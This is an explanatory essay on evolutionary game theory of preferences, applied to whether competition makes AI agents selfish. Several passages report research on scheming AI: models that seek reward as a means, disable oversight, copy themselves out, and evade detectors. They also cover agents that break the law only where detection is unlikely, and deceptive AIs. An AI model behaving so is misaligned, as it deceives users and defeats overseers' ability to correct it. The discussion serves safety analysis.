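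By the main theorem, the agent whose κ equals σ is stable against every type that would behave differently, as long as it has a unique best reply at each of its equilibria. A type with a single resident behaviour that differs from this agent's is unstable if the set of possible types is rich enough to include a mutant that can invade it.

Suppose residents play x and a rare mutant plays y. The mutant meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and another mutant with probability σ, so it earns (1 − σ) π(y, x) + σ π(y, y) on average. This is the utility function of *homo moralis* with κ = σ. Residents with that utility function therefore already play the strategy that would earn a mutant the most, so a mutant can do no better than copy them.

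In the earlier hawk–dove example, selfish agents play hawk half the time and earn an average of 0.5. According to the formula, agents with κ = ½ play hawk one time in six and earn an average of about 0.94. At κ = 1, nobody plays hawk and everyone earns 1.

This kind of morality can depend on whom a person is dealing with. If someone plays one game with siblings and another with strangers in a market, the theory predicts that they will be moral with their siblings and selfish in the market. Likewise, if new values arise within one group and people can see who belongs to which group, the model predicts some morality within groups and none between them.

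### A gap in the theorem

The theorem as published is false. *Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020) gives a counterexample in which two players contribute to a shared project, and the square of each player's contribution is subtracted from that player's payoff. Assortativity is ½. In a population of moralists with κ = ½, everyone contributes 1.5 and gets a payoff of 3.75. A mutant then enters that likes contributing 1.45 and 1.55 equally, likes anything in between less, and tosses a coin to choose between its two favourites. Its payoff is about 3.75124, slightly more than the moralists get.

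The mutant gains because, in this game, two unequal contributions produce slightly more than two equal ones with the same average. Mutants who toss separate coins often contribute unequal amounts. The moralist's second term covers only cases in which both players contribute the same amount, so it leaves this gain out.

Alger and Weibull's proof relied on a lemma that requires mutants to have concave utility functions, but their theorem did not include this requirement. Concavity rules out mutants that have two separate favourites and like the options between them less. Akdeniz and colleagues repair the theorem by admitting only mutants whose utility functions are concave at the relevant equilibria. They consider the failure relatively minor, and for many games it probably is. But the repaired theorem covers fewer preferences, and nothing about evolution prevents an agent from having two favourites.

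They found a larger problem when they compared moralists with ordinary altruists, who give the other player's payoff a weight α and add it to their own. In a game where the project depends only on the larger contribution, moralists with κ = ½ have to randomise, and they earn about 4.33. A mutant that tosses a coin between contributing 0.5 and 2.5 earns 4.75 among them. Altruists with α = ½ earn 5 in the same game, while a mutant that makes any fixed contribution earns at most 4.5 among them.

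Akdeniz and colleagues then tried a moralist who imagines both players using the same lottery instead of making the same contribution. This version resists invasion better, but any equilibrium among such moralists, with κ equal to assortativity, is also an equilibrium among altruists with the same α. In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (2023), Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen found the same pattern when players can coordinate on different roles. Either the moralist behaves differently from the altruist and a mutant can invade, or the difference almost disappears. They also point out that if a game has no equilibrium of the permitted kind, the moralist counts as stable by default, because there is no equilibrium in which it could do worse than a mutant.

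### Helping for different reasons

In some games moralists and altruists behave the same way. Suppose each of two players can help the other, which lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. When a moralist helps, her own payoff falls by 1, but the payoff she would get if both players acted as she does rises by 2. She therefore helps if 2κ − (1 − κ) is positive, that is, if κ exceeds 1/3. An altruist loses 1 by helping and values the other player's gain at 3α, so he helps if α exceeds 1/3.

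Now let assortativity be ½. If nobody helps, everyone earns 0. A rare type that helps gives up 1, but half the time its partner is of the same type and helps too, so it earns 3/2 − 1 = ½ on average and spreads. Once everyone helps, everyone earns 2. A rare type that doesn't help gives up nothing, but half the time its partner doesn't help either, so it earns only 3/2 on average, which is less than 2, and dies out.

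| Rare type among helpers | What it wants | Does it help? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo oeconomicus* | Its own payoff | No | 1.5 |
| Moralist, κ = 0.4 | Mostly its own payoff, partly to do what would be best if both did it | Yes | 2 |
| Moralist, κ = 0.5 | The same two things, equally | Yes | 2 |
| Altruist, α = 0.5 | Its own payoff and, half as much, the other's | Yes | 2 |
| Committed helper | To help, whatever comes of it | Yes | 2 |

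Selection removes *Homo oeconomicus* from this population, so competition partly explains motives here. But the other four types earn the same payoff, so selection does not change their proportions. Although the stable κ equals assortativity under the theorem, any moralist with κ above 1/3 would do equally well in this game.

### Behavioural clones

Behavioural clones are types that have different preferences but act alike, and therefore earn the same. Alger and Weibull recognise that such clones prevent any type in a rich enough set from being evolutionarily stable against all others. Suppose the residents play x. A rich set contains a type that likes x best whatever the other player does. If a few individuals of this type arrive, everybody still plays x and earns the same, so the residents lack the strict advantage that stability requires. The theorem therefore excludes types that behave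 like the residents.

One could loosen the definition so that a tie is enough. Stable types would then exist, but there would be many. In the donation game they would include moralists, altruists and committed helpers, and the theory would not predict which of these a population will contain.

Under the replicator equation, each type's share stays constant if only clones are present. In a finite population, the shares change by chance. If nothing favours any type, each type's probability of eventually replacing the rest equals its initial share. A population that starts with 95% altruists and 5% committed helpers has a 5% chance of ending with only committed helpers. Competition explains why everyone helps, but the population's final motives depend on its history and on luck.

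The argument does not apply to goals that lead to worse conduct, which still lose however many clones the winner has. Alger and Weibull compare the behaviour of two types when the mutant is vanishingly rare, so types that look like clones may diverge as the mutant spreads. Akdeniz and colleagues constructed such a mutant, which earns ε²/4 more than the residents when its share of the population is ε. At a share of 10%, this advantage is only 0.0025.

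Akdeniz and colleagues note that a type with no advantage of its own, even a true clone, may allow another type to invade. Mice, for example, can become common by chance among Retaliators, and Hawks can then invade. How an agent would behave in circumstances that have not yet arisen can therefore matter a great deal, although selection has not acted on that behavior.

### Whether new situations separate the clones

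Agents play many different games over their lives. Types that behave alike in one game will often behave differently in another, and selection can then act on the difference. Someone who thinks competition determines goals can therefore argue that the donation game is too simple, and that only one set of preferences would survive across a wide enough variety of games.

This is true of many clones. Suppose a helper still gives up 1 and assortativity is still ½, but the benefit to the recipient varies. Helping does better than not helping when the benefit is above 2. A moralist with κ = 0.4 helps only when it is above 2.5, so she fails to help when it is between 2 and 2.5. A moralist with κ = 1 helps whenever it is above 1, which is too often. The committed helper would give up 1 even to give someone 0.1. If all these cases occur often enough, selection will remove all three types.

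The moralist with κ = ½ and the altruist with α = ½ still cannot be told apart, because they make the same choice for every cost and benefit. In the hawk–dove game, too, both play hawk one time in six. A different kind of game can separate them, such as one that Ariel Rubinstein suggested to Alger and Weibull. Players earn nothing if they choose the same option. If they choose differently, the one who picked the first option earns 2 and the other earns 1. A complete moralist (κ = 1) tosses a fair coin, since that would be best if everyone did it. She would still toss it in a country where everybody else picks the first option, whereas a complete altruist (α = 1) would always pick the second option there and let his partner earn 2.

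A variety of games can therefore separate even moralists from altruists, but it also creates new ways for agents with different goals to behave identically. If people can tell their games apart, Alger and Weibull expect them to evolve a separate degree of morality for each one. An agent with a separate motive for each game could behave exactly like an agent whose one general goal is to spread copies of its type, and who works out how best to do that in each game.

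Selection also cannot act on differences that would appear only in situations that have never occurred, and it acts slowly when those situations are rare or have little effect on fitness. Suppose two types differ only in an emergency that one individual in a hundred faces, and the wrong choice reduces fitness by 1%. The better type has an average advantage of 0.01% per generation. By the replicator equation, it would need about 92,000 generations to grow from 1% of the population to 99%.

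### Wanting fitness as a means

More variety in the games does much less to separate an agent that wants fitness for its own sake from one that wants it as a means. Suppose Bostrom's agent, which wants only to count grains of sand, reasons that more copies of itself will eventually count more sand. In the donation game, it helps whenever helping will leave more copies, and it recalculates if the benefit changes. In each new game, it makes the same choice as an agent that simply wants copies, provided it reasons equally well.

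In these models, a utility function ranks the possible pairs of moves in one game, and Alger and Weibull treat utility functions that give the same ranking as a single type. If more copies always mean more sand counted, the two agents rank every pair in the same order, so they count as the same type. Even a theorem that picked out exactly one type would therefore not show whether its members wanted fitness as an end or as a means.

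The two agents behave differently when they can give up fitness to count sand. If the sand-counter stops to count, it has less time and fewer resources for making copies, and selection works against it. A patient sand-counter will wait as long as it expects that copies made now will allow more counting later, but not if it expects to lose its only chance to count. It also has to remember why copies are useful, and this extra reasoning may take time or go wrong. The size of these disadvantages determines whether an agent can keep up by strategy stealing, which means copying the most competitive strategy of an agent with another goal.

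This kind of clone needs foresight. A mouse can't reason that it should have offspring to achieve something else, so such clones hardly matter for mice. They matter a little for people, since some want heirs to run the family firm. They matter most for agents that understand the process that selects them and can plan for what happens afterwards.

### Motives that fit the same training

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) makes much the same point about trained AI systems. Developers train these systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores what the model does and strengthens whatever in the model led to high scores. The model has no offspring, so the paper describes competition between "cognitive patterns", computations inside the model that influence its actions. A pattern is fit if the behaviour it produces gives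 it influence when the model goes into use. Influence replaces a type's share of the population, and reward replaces the material payoff.

In their example, a model learns to write code, and its reward depends on how many tests the code passes and on a score from a second model. Three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum reward:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or influence itself, for its own sake.
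- A *schemer* wants something that influence would bring later, such as a world with more paperclips, and seeks reward as a means.
- A *kludge* is a bundle of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the second model, with weights that happen to produce the best-rewarded behaviour.

The schemer is in the same position as the sand-counter, and the kludge resembles a person with a different degree of morality for each game. *AI Goals Forecast*, which accompanies the AI 2027 scenario of AI development, similarly lists both a goal of scoring highly and goals that correlate with high scores only in training.

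A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains why the difference matters even though all three kinds behave the same way during training. Once people are using the model, a schemer may try to disable oversight or steer the training of later models, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. A kludge of motives tuned to the training tasks is less likely to pursue such unfamiliar strategies competently.

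The motive that developers intend may not be among these. If some tests contain errors, a model that writes correct code will fail them, and a model that writes whatever passes will get more reward. Selection on reward then works against the intended motive. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, this makes the intended motive less likely but does not rule it out, because training does not optimise behaviour arbitrarily hard. Many models current in late 2025 had probably finished training without trying some of the tricks that would have got them more reward.

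More varied training separates some of these motives. A kludge that works on familiar tasks may do badly on a new one, and training then strengthens more general motives, including those of fitness-seekers and schemers. Developers can also run what Mallen and Shlegeris call "honest tests", in which they credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward takes the offer and reveals its motive. But a schemer that recognises the consequences will refuse because it wants the developers to deploy it, and a model with the motives the developers intended will also refuse, so the test can fail to distinguish between them.

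Schemers are not always perfect clones, however. One might give up influence in order to copy itself out of the company's computers, or make a deal with its developers. It might also mistake a test for a real opportunity, and further training could then remove the motive. These cases correspond to the sand-counter stopping to count, and they arise more often if the agent is impatient or judges its situation badly.

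When several motives would produce the same behaviour, Mallen and Shlegeris look to "implicit priors", the other features of training that make some motives more likely. A bias towards simplicity may favour a single general goal over a long list. A bias towards speed may count against schemers, which have to work out each time why reward is useful. On the other hand, there are more ways to be a schemer, because a great many long-term goals would lead to scheming. One reader objected that such counting proves nothing unless we know which motives neural networks tend to learn. That seems right, and it applies to clones generally, since we can't infer how often each goal arises from the number of goals compatible with the same behaviour.

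The model also leaves out some things that could matter more than selection. One is reflection, in which an AI system thinks about its own motives and changes them. According to the follow-up post, this may be the main influence on what such systems will want. Another is the order in which a system learns things. If it tries a trick early, receives a penalty and never tries it again, it may keep a motive that would have lost to a subtler version of the trick.

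Unlike natural selection, AI developers can try to tell clones apart by examining the computations inside a model as well as its behaviour. If they could reliably recognise a scheming motive, they could select against it even when the model behaved perfectly. Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that current methods are robust enough to shape motives this way. Training a model until a detector stops flagging it may leave the motive in place, in a form the detector misses.

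## Selection when preferences are visible or costly

When people can see what someone wants, they can predict what that person will do and act accordingly. Take the A-or-B game again, where matching on A gives each player 2, matching on B gives each player 1 and a mismatch gives them nothing. Suppose a population of payoff-maximisers has settled on B, and a newcomer arrives who insists on A. If the residents can see this preference, they choose A whenever they meet the newcomer, because B would earn them nothing. The newcomer then earns 2, while residents earn 1 with each other.

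The newcomer's preference works as a commitment. It benefits the newcomer because others know the newcomer would choose A even at a loss. Economists usually trace this idea to Thomas Schelling, who wrote about the strategic value of binding oneself. Robert Frank later argued that emotions can also commit people in this way, since a person with a visible conscience is a safer partner than one who will cheat whenever it is advantageous.

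### Why a slight bias can pay

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, showed that such advantages are very common. In their model, two players choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how much to produce. Each maximises its true payoff plus a "disposition", which might be altruism, spite, overconfidence or a concern for status. The strength of the disposition, τ, can be positive, negative or zero. Players see each other's dispositions, and types with higher true payoffs spread.

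Let x be a player's own action, y the other player's action and π the player's true payoff. A small change in τ alters that payoff at the rate

dπ/dτ = (∂π/∂x)(dx/dτ) + (∂π/∂y)(dy/dτ)

The first term is the direct effect of the player's own changed behaviour. It is zero because an unbiased player has already chosen the x that maximises its payoff, where ∂π/∂x = 0. The second term is the effect of the other player's response, and it is generally not zero. A slight bias in one direction or the other therefore raises the payoff.

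Heifetz and colleagues illustrate this with a game that could describe two firms selling similar products. With example numbers, a firm that produces x while its rival produces y earns x(19 − x − y/2). An overconfident firm thinks each unit it produces will earn τ more than it will. If neither firm is biased, each produces 7.6 and earns 57.76. If one firm is visibly overconfident, it produces more, and its unbiased rival responds by producing less.

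| Bias of one firm (τ) | Loss from its own choice | Gain from its rival's response | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 57.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.051 | 57.81 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 58.02 |

Some small bias almost always brings a net gain, because making the bias ten times smaller makes the gain about ten times smaller but the loss a hundred times smaller.

Selection in this example leads both firms to a bias of 1. Each then earns 56, less than if both had stayed unbiased. A firm that gave up its overconfidence would earn even less, 55.75, because its rival would keep producing a lot.

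The theorem covers almost every game of this smooth kind and almost every family of dispositions, but not games with only a few possible moves, where a slight bias may leave behaviour unchanged. In the earlier helping game (cost 1, benefit 3), for instance, an altruist who puts a weight below 1/3 on the other player's payoff still refuses to help, so gains nothing from being visibly altruistic.

The theorem shows that pure payoff-maximisers will not take over, but not what will replace them, which depends partly on the dispositions available. If the firms could differ in spite or altruism instead of overconfidence, selection would lead them to a weight of −0.2 on the other's payoff, and each would earn about 56.4. The same competition can thus produce firms with quite different motives.

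Which preferences selection favours also depends on the game. If each firm's output helped the other, so that the payoff was x(19 − x + y/2), selection would favour altruists who put a weight of 1/3 on the other firm's payoff. They would earn about 169 each, compared with 160 for selfish players and 180.5 under full cooperation. Alger and Weibull stress that the altruists' success does not depend on meeting one another, because an altruist's larger contribution makes it worthwhile for even a selfish partner to contribute more. They suggest that visible altruism would therefore evolve more readily among people who hunt big game, where one hunter's effort makes another's more useful, than among people who gather scarce food.

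A similar argument applies to firms that hire managers. Alger and Weibull describe a model by Fershtman and Judd in which the owners of two competing firms care only about profit. Each owner does better by rewarding the manager partly for sales, provided the rival knows about the contract, because the rival then expects high output and reduces its own. Milton Friedman had argued that firms that did not behave roughly as profit-maximisers would not stay in business for long. In this model, the managers of successful firms do not aim to maximise profit, although the owners chose the managers' incentives to increase profit.

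### Newcomers who recognise each other

Dekel and colleagues also found that when preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give a higher payoff if everyone used it.

In the A-or-B game, suppose all the residents choose B and are so fond of it that nobody can persuade them to switch. A few newcomers arrive who choose A with each other and B with residents. If the newcomers' share of the population is ε, their average payoff is

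(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 2 = 1 + ε

The residents earn 1, so the newcomers spread.

In one version of the argument, the newcomers are indifferent between all outcomes, so any choice is consistent with their preferences. They happen to follow a convention of choosing A with their own kind. In this case, selection produces efficient behaviour even though the newcomers do not prefer the efficient outcome.

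Visible preferences can also sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where hidden preferences lead everyone to defect. Suppose residents in the helping game like to help those who help and to refuse those who refuse, so they each earn 2 when they meet. A newcomer that never helps would earn 3 from a resident who helped, but the residents can see its preference and refuse, so it earns nothing.

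The outcome may be inefficient if only a few types are possible. Alger and Weibull discuss a model by Banerjee and Weibull with only payoff-maximisers, committed hawks and committed doves. With the payoffs from the earlier hawk–dove game, payoff-maximisers average 0.5 among themselves, but they retreat when they recognise a committed hawk, so the hawk gets 2. Hawks spread until they make up 60% of the population. At that point everyone averages only 0.2. If more types were possible, a type that acted like a hawk towards others but shared peacefully with its own kind could invade.

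However, adding more types can undo the efficiency result. Dekel and colleagues let people care about what both players do, but not about what the other player wants. *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* (Herold and Kuzmics, 2009) removes this restriction. Its residents can treat their own type well and try to minimise the payoff of anyone else. In the A-or-B game, such residents can limit a newcomer's payoff to at most 2/3 per meeting. A small group of newcomers then earns less than the residents, even if its members always choose A with each other, so the inefficient outcome B is stable again.

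Herold and Kuzmics found that almost any outcome can be stable if everyone behaves alike and earns more than a hostile opponent could limit them to. So even when preferences are visible, which behaviour survives depends on whether residents ignore newcomers' preferences or punish them for having the wrong ones.

### Partial visibility and mimics

People can often make only a rough guess at what others want. Suppose that in the A-or-B game each player independently recognises the other's type with probability p. Newcomers choose A only when they recognise another newcomer. If one recognises the other but the other doesn't recognise it, they choose differently and both earn nothing. Their average payoff is

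1 + ε(3p² − 2p)

This exceeds the residents' payoff only if p is greater than 2/3. A newcomer who always chooses A in a population of payoff-maximisers needs less recognition, because it earns about 2p, which is more than 1 if p is greater than ½.

Heifetz and colleagues found that partial visibility can also be enough in their production game, where players see each other's bias plus a random error of limited size. Selection still does not eliminate overconfidence, and under some further conditions it leads to the same level of bias as full visibility. This is only one example, and they could not extend their general theorem to noisy observation because such games often have many equilibria, and different equilibria give different answers.

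A more serious problem is that others usually see only signs of a preference, and a mimic can fake those signs. The lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* point out that selection would favour a type that appeared to have the useful preference but secretly maximised its payoff. In the helping game, a mimic who looks like a helper earns 3 from a real helper instead of 2. Among overconfident firms, one that only pretends to be overconfident earns 56.25 while the others earn 56. If mimics become common, the signs stop being informative and selection works much as it does when preferences are hidden.

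Mimicry threatens a commitment only when the useful preference sometimes requires giving up a payoff. Once everyone in the A-or-B game has settled on A, a mimic gains nothing by secretly wanting payoffs, because A already pays best. When the preference does require a sacrifice, biases can still survive if faking them is costly. Heifetz and colleagues report a version in which the cost of a false signal rises with the square of the distance between the signal and the truth, and selection again leads to a non-zero bias.

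### Fixed actions and complexity costs

In most models of visible preferences, everyone responds rationally to what others want, which makes them exploitable. Overconfidence is profitable because an unbiased firm cuts its production when it meets an overconfident rival. A firm that always produced 7.6 would not give the rival this advantage. A rival with a bias of 1 would earn 57.51 against it, while two firms that always produced 7.6 would each earn 57.76.

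DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022), in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, added fixed actions of this kind to a model of altruism and spite. They found that rational agents with altruistic or spiteful preferences can still persist, but so can agents that always take the action selfish players would settle on. None of these types is an ESS, because other types that behave the same way earn the same payoff and can drift into the population. For example, an agent that always repeats the altruists' usual action does as well among altruists as they do.

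DiGiovanni and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for complexity. Rational agents receive a slightly larger penalty because working out the best response to each opponent takes more thought than repeating an action. In a single game, any difference in penalty breaks the tie. Agents that repeat the altruists' action displace the altruists, and agents with a more profitable fixed action then displace those agents. The only ESS left is the fixed action that selfish players would settle on.

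The result can reverse when agents play several games. An agent with fixed actions must store a suitable one for each game, while an altruist can apply the same concern for others in all of them. If each stored action or preference reduces fitness, one general preference may reduce it less than many separate actions.

To test this, DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated groups of ten agents playing two games that differed in how much each player's action helped or harmed the other. In each of 30 rounds, an agent usually switched to the best response to a randomly chosen opponent. When the penalty for each stored item was high enough, the groups almost always ended up with rational agents that shared one preference. Games with strong benefits to others favoured altruism, and games with strong harms favoured spite. If players' actions hardly affected each other in either game, concern for others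 disappeared.

These simulations show that complexity costs can sustain altruism or spite, but not that real costs are high enough to do so. DiGiovanni and colleagues set the cost per item at roughly the lowest level that made rational agents win. In one set of simulations it was 0.0015, less than 1% of what selfish players earned in either game but 150 times the assumed cost of reasoning. They acknowledge that this ratio might look unrealistic, but argue that a general ability to reason might have a modest fixed cost, whereas learning a separate habit for every situation, and recognising when to use it, keeps adding costs.

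Complexity costs also make it harder for newcomers to invade by recognising each other. Suppose that recognising partners and choosing differently with each type lowers a newcomer's payoff by c. Newcomers who make up a share ε of the population then earn 1 + ε − c in the A-or-B game, so they do worse than the residents until ε exceeds c. An arbitrarily small group can no longer invade, but if c is 0.01, a group that makes up 2% of the population still can.

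Selection can separate agents that behave identically if one uses less time or energy to reach the same decision. The effect is slow if the saving is small. It favours goals that take little time or energy to pursue, but this does little to determine what those goals are. For example, wanting as much grain as possible takes no more reasoning than wanting as many poppies as possible.

DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen when developers train AI agents together by reinforcement learning. Training often penalises complicated strategies, and neural networks may be biased towards simple ones. These agents might therefore acquire general altruistic or spiteful preferences, to the extent that their training tasks satisfy the model's assumptions.

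### AI that makes cooperation credible

AI could also provide a commitment that works even if no one can read preferences. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model people who choose an AI agent to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect. Players see which AI their opponent has chosen but not what the opponent wants. Some players are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who prefer to cooperate if they think the other side probably will.

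In Ao and Wu's numerical example, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator earns nothing. Conditional cooperators also get private satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation, but this satisfaction does not count towards fitness. Without AI, if fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, nobody trusts anyone enough to cooperate. Everyone defects and earns 1, so selection favours neither type.

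Suppose that 40% of people are conditional cooperators and moral AI becomes available. In equilibrium, 70% of the conditional cooperators adopt it. Other conditional cooperators see this and cooperate with the adopters, but selfish people also see it and exploit them. Conditional cooperators earn about 1.31 on average and selfish people earn 2.12. Everyone is better off than before, but selfish people gain more, so their share grows.

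Ao and Wu call moral AI "self-liquidating". As conditional cooperators become rarer, moral AI is less likely to meet someone who will cooperate with it, so fewer people want it. The share of conditional cooperators falls towards one in six, where demand for moral AI disappears. Everyone then defects, as they did originally, but fewer people would like to cooperate than before.

Partial visibility softens this effect. If people recognise an opponent's AI only 80% of the time, moral AI loses its appeal sooner, and the share of conditional cooperators stops falling at about 21%. If the AI's constraint fails 10% of the time, so that its user can occasionally defect, moral AI stays attractive for longer and the share falls to about 15.5%.

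The outcome can change if people may refuse to interact. In one equilibrium, everybody uses moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people use it too, because otherwise they would have no partners. Everyone then earns 3, so selection against conditional cooperators stops. But Ao and Wu also find equilibria in which people can refuse to interact and selfish people still do better.

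The erosion therefore depends on the kind of commitment. The visible cooperators in the helping game can refuse to help someone they recognise as selfish, whereas Ao and Wu's moral AI must cooperate with everyone. Ao and Wu mention earlier work by Moshe Tennenholtz on programs that read each other's code before acting. Such a program can choose to cooperate only when the other program will cooperate too, so its user is much harder to exploit.

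Ao and Wu's result comes from a theoretical model and is about the preferences of people who use AI. It requires those preferences to change through inheritance or through imitation of those who earn more. If that takes generations, AI systems and the rules that govern them will probably change long before the effect is complete.

### Terminal goals that others can see

When others can see an agent's dispositions, selection can act on dispositions that the agent never has to use. For example, a visible willingness to hit back can deter an attack, so the agent benefits without fighting.

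To respond in this way, others only need to predict what an agent will do. The patient sand-counter and an agent that wants copies for their own sake may behave identically for a very long time. A partner that cares only about their behaviour during that time will treat them alike, even if it can see their terminal goals. A partner that also cares about what happens later has a reason to treat them differently if it can foresee that the sand-counter will one day abandon their joint work to count sand.

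Residents like those in Herold and Kuzmics's model could also punish newcomers for having a different terminal goal, even if the newcomers behaved exactly like the residents. Selection would then act on the terminal goal itself and could keep it the same across the population. But it could preserve the goal of counting sand as well as the goal of making copies, so the surviving goal would depend largely on which became common first.

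## The argument that competition will make AI agents selfish

The models discussed so far do not show, in general, what goals competition gives agents. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), director of the Center for AI Safety, nevertheless predicts that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development.

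He illustrates the argument with a story about firms. A company lets an AI write emails, drops the human checks after months without a mistake, and eventually gives the AI a bank account and vague instructions such as "plan a new marketing campaign". Companies that supervise their AIs more closely work more slowly and lose business. People still decide which AIs to use, but competition keeps them from choosing the safer ones.

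### Whether natural selection applies to AI

Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the Lewontin conditions. AIs vary because people want them for different jobs. They inherit traits because developers copy and adjust earlier systems, and even a model trained from scratch may reuse an old design or old data. They differ in fitness because users adopt some more than others.

These claims are hard to dispute, and AIs can meet the conditions even more literally. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes language models that reproduce with heritable variation inside a computing environment that runs and trains them. Selection made them better at replicating. In longer lineages, content that affected replication adapted, while neutral content drifted, much as the shares of behavioural clones do.

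However, the conditions alone don't show which way a population will change. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which covers anything that varies and passes on its traits. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives it in a form equivalent to

Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + E(z′ − z)

Here z is any trait, z̄ is its average in the population, f is fitness and f̄ is average fitness. The covariance is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term is the average change in the trait from parents (z) to their successors (z′), weighted by each parent's number of successors.

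Suppose 20% of AIs deceive their users and each deceiver leaves 5% more successors than an honest AI. Selection alone would raise the share of deceivers to about 20.8%. If developers also make one in ten of the deceivers' successors honest, the share falls to about 18.7%, even though selection still favours deception.

Redesign can also lower fitness. Harris models AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. Without further assumptions, average fitness can fall forever, since each AI might design a less fit successor. Average fitness converges to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself.

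### How strong the pressure is

Hendrycks argues that the strength of selection depends on how quickly AIs adapt, how much they vary and how fiercely their makers compete. He sees little use in separating natural from artificial selection, because a firm that picks an AI to stay competitive is doing what competition requires. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) reply that people can select AIs for docility, much as they do when they domesticate animals.

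Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves, and even their makers don't fully understand them. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but they might have done so even without rivals.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied such choices in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, with more than 300 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step by developing safely or 1.5 steps by developing unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

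Players often chose unsafe development, and did so no less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind tended to take more risks than those ahead. This fits Hendrycks's story, but the results about opponents and falling behind come from exploratory analyses. Every player was also in a race, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would act without one.

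Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the game. With strong selection and a low maximum risk, players who always chose unsafe development did best. At the highest risk, the most successful strategy was to start safely and then respond to the opponent's last move. So even in a race, which strategy does best depends on how much unsafe development can harm the player who chooses it.

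### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks describes selfishness as "egoistic or nepotistic behavior which increases propagation, often at the expense of others". "Nepotistic" behavior includes helping one's own kind, so an AI that sacrifices itself for similar AIs still counts as selfish. A worker bee that dies defending its hive is also selfish by this definition, because its relatives carry much of the same genetic information.

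In Hendrycks's 2024 lecture slides, also called *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, selfishness is "defined behaviorally, not as a matter of intent". By this definition, an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless has acted selfishly, even if it doesn't know what a human is. Hendrycks (2023) also writes in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* that selfishness doesn't require malice or sentience.

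The word "often" matters because, if any behaviour that increases an AI's propagation is selfish, it is nearly true by definition that selection favours selfishness. An AI tutor might teach so well that pupils recommend it to their friends and it replaces a worse tutor. It would have spread at a rival's expense, but that would be no reason to worry. The slides and Hendrycks's later textbook, the AI Safety Book, leave out "often" and require that the behaviour disadvantage others. Even under that definition, the prediction is alarming only if those others are people.

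Near the start of his paper, Hendrycks restates the prediction as a claim that influential AIs will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". This doesn't follow from the definition, because the tutor may want only for its pupils to learn.

### Breaking the law and getting caught

In Hendrycks's main example, companies give AIs goals such as designing a car, along with constraints such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company might tell its AI "don't get caught breaking the law" instead. That AI may obey the law nearly all the time, but it can break the law when doing so would be profitable and hard to detect. Hendrycks expects such agents to outperform more constrained ones.

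Suppose each law-abiding agent leaves one copy per generation and each unconstrained agent leaves an average of 1.05. The ratio of unconstrained to law-abiding agents then grows by 5% per generation. If 1% of agents are unconstrained at first, they make up half the population after about 94 generations. That takes nearly eight years at one generation a month, or about three months at one a day.

Now suppose that getting caught reduces an agent's fitness by one unit, which is as much as a law-abiding agent gains in a generation. If the chance of getting caught is d, unconstrained agents leave 1.05 − d copies on average.

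| Chance of getting caught | Copies per unconstrained agent | What happens to their share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | Rises from 1% to half in about 94 generations |
| 3% | 1.02 | Rises from 1% to half in about 232 generations |
| 5% | 1.00 | Stays the same |
| 10% | 0.95 | Falls from half to 1% in about 90 generations |

The break-even chance of getting caught is the gain from breaking the law divided by the penalty. If the penalty is 20 times the gain, any chance above 5% is enough to reverse the result.

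But an agent that is trying not to get caught will choose when to break the law, so whether lawbreaking spreads depends on the chance of getting caught in the cases it chooses. Suppose the agent gets one opportunity per generation, and the chance of getting caught is 1% for half of these opportunities and 19% for the other half, an average of 10%. An agent that takes every opportunity loses 0.05 per generation. One that takes only the safer half gains 0.02, which is enough for it to spread.

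AIs with the same weights and infrastructure can also all fail at once, as Lo and Zhao (2026) stress in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Similarly, a developer could withdraw nearly every copy of a model after catching one. In the example, a lineage would then grow by 5% in a good generation and shrink to a twentieth of its size in a bad one. One bad generation would cancel out about 61 good ones, so the break-even rate would fall from 5% to about 1.6%.

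The model is about constraints, and it leaves terminal goals open. Both agents may want the same thing, such as a well-designed car.

If enforcement is strict everywhere, an agent that only wants to avoid getting caught behaves exactly like a law-abiding one, so it can survive until enforcement weakens. Hendrycks, citing the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, similarly argues that societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without getting rid of them, partly because people restrain themselves when they are likely to be punished.

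### Whether AIs would help people anyway

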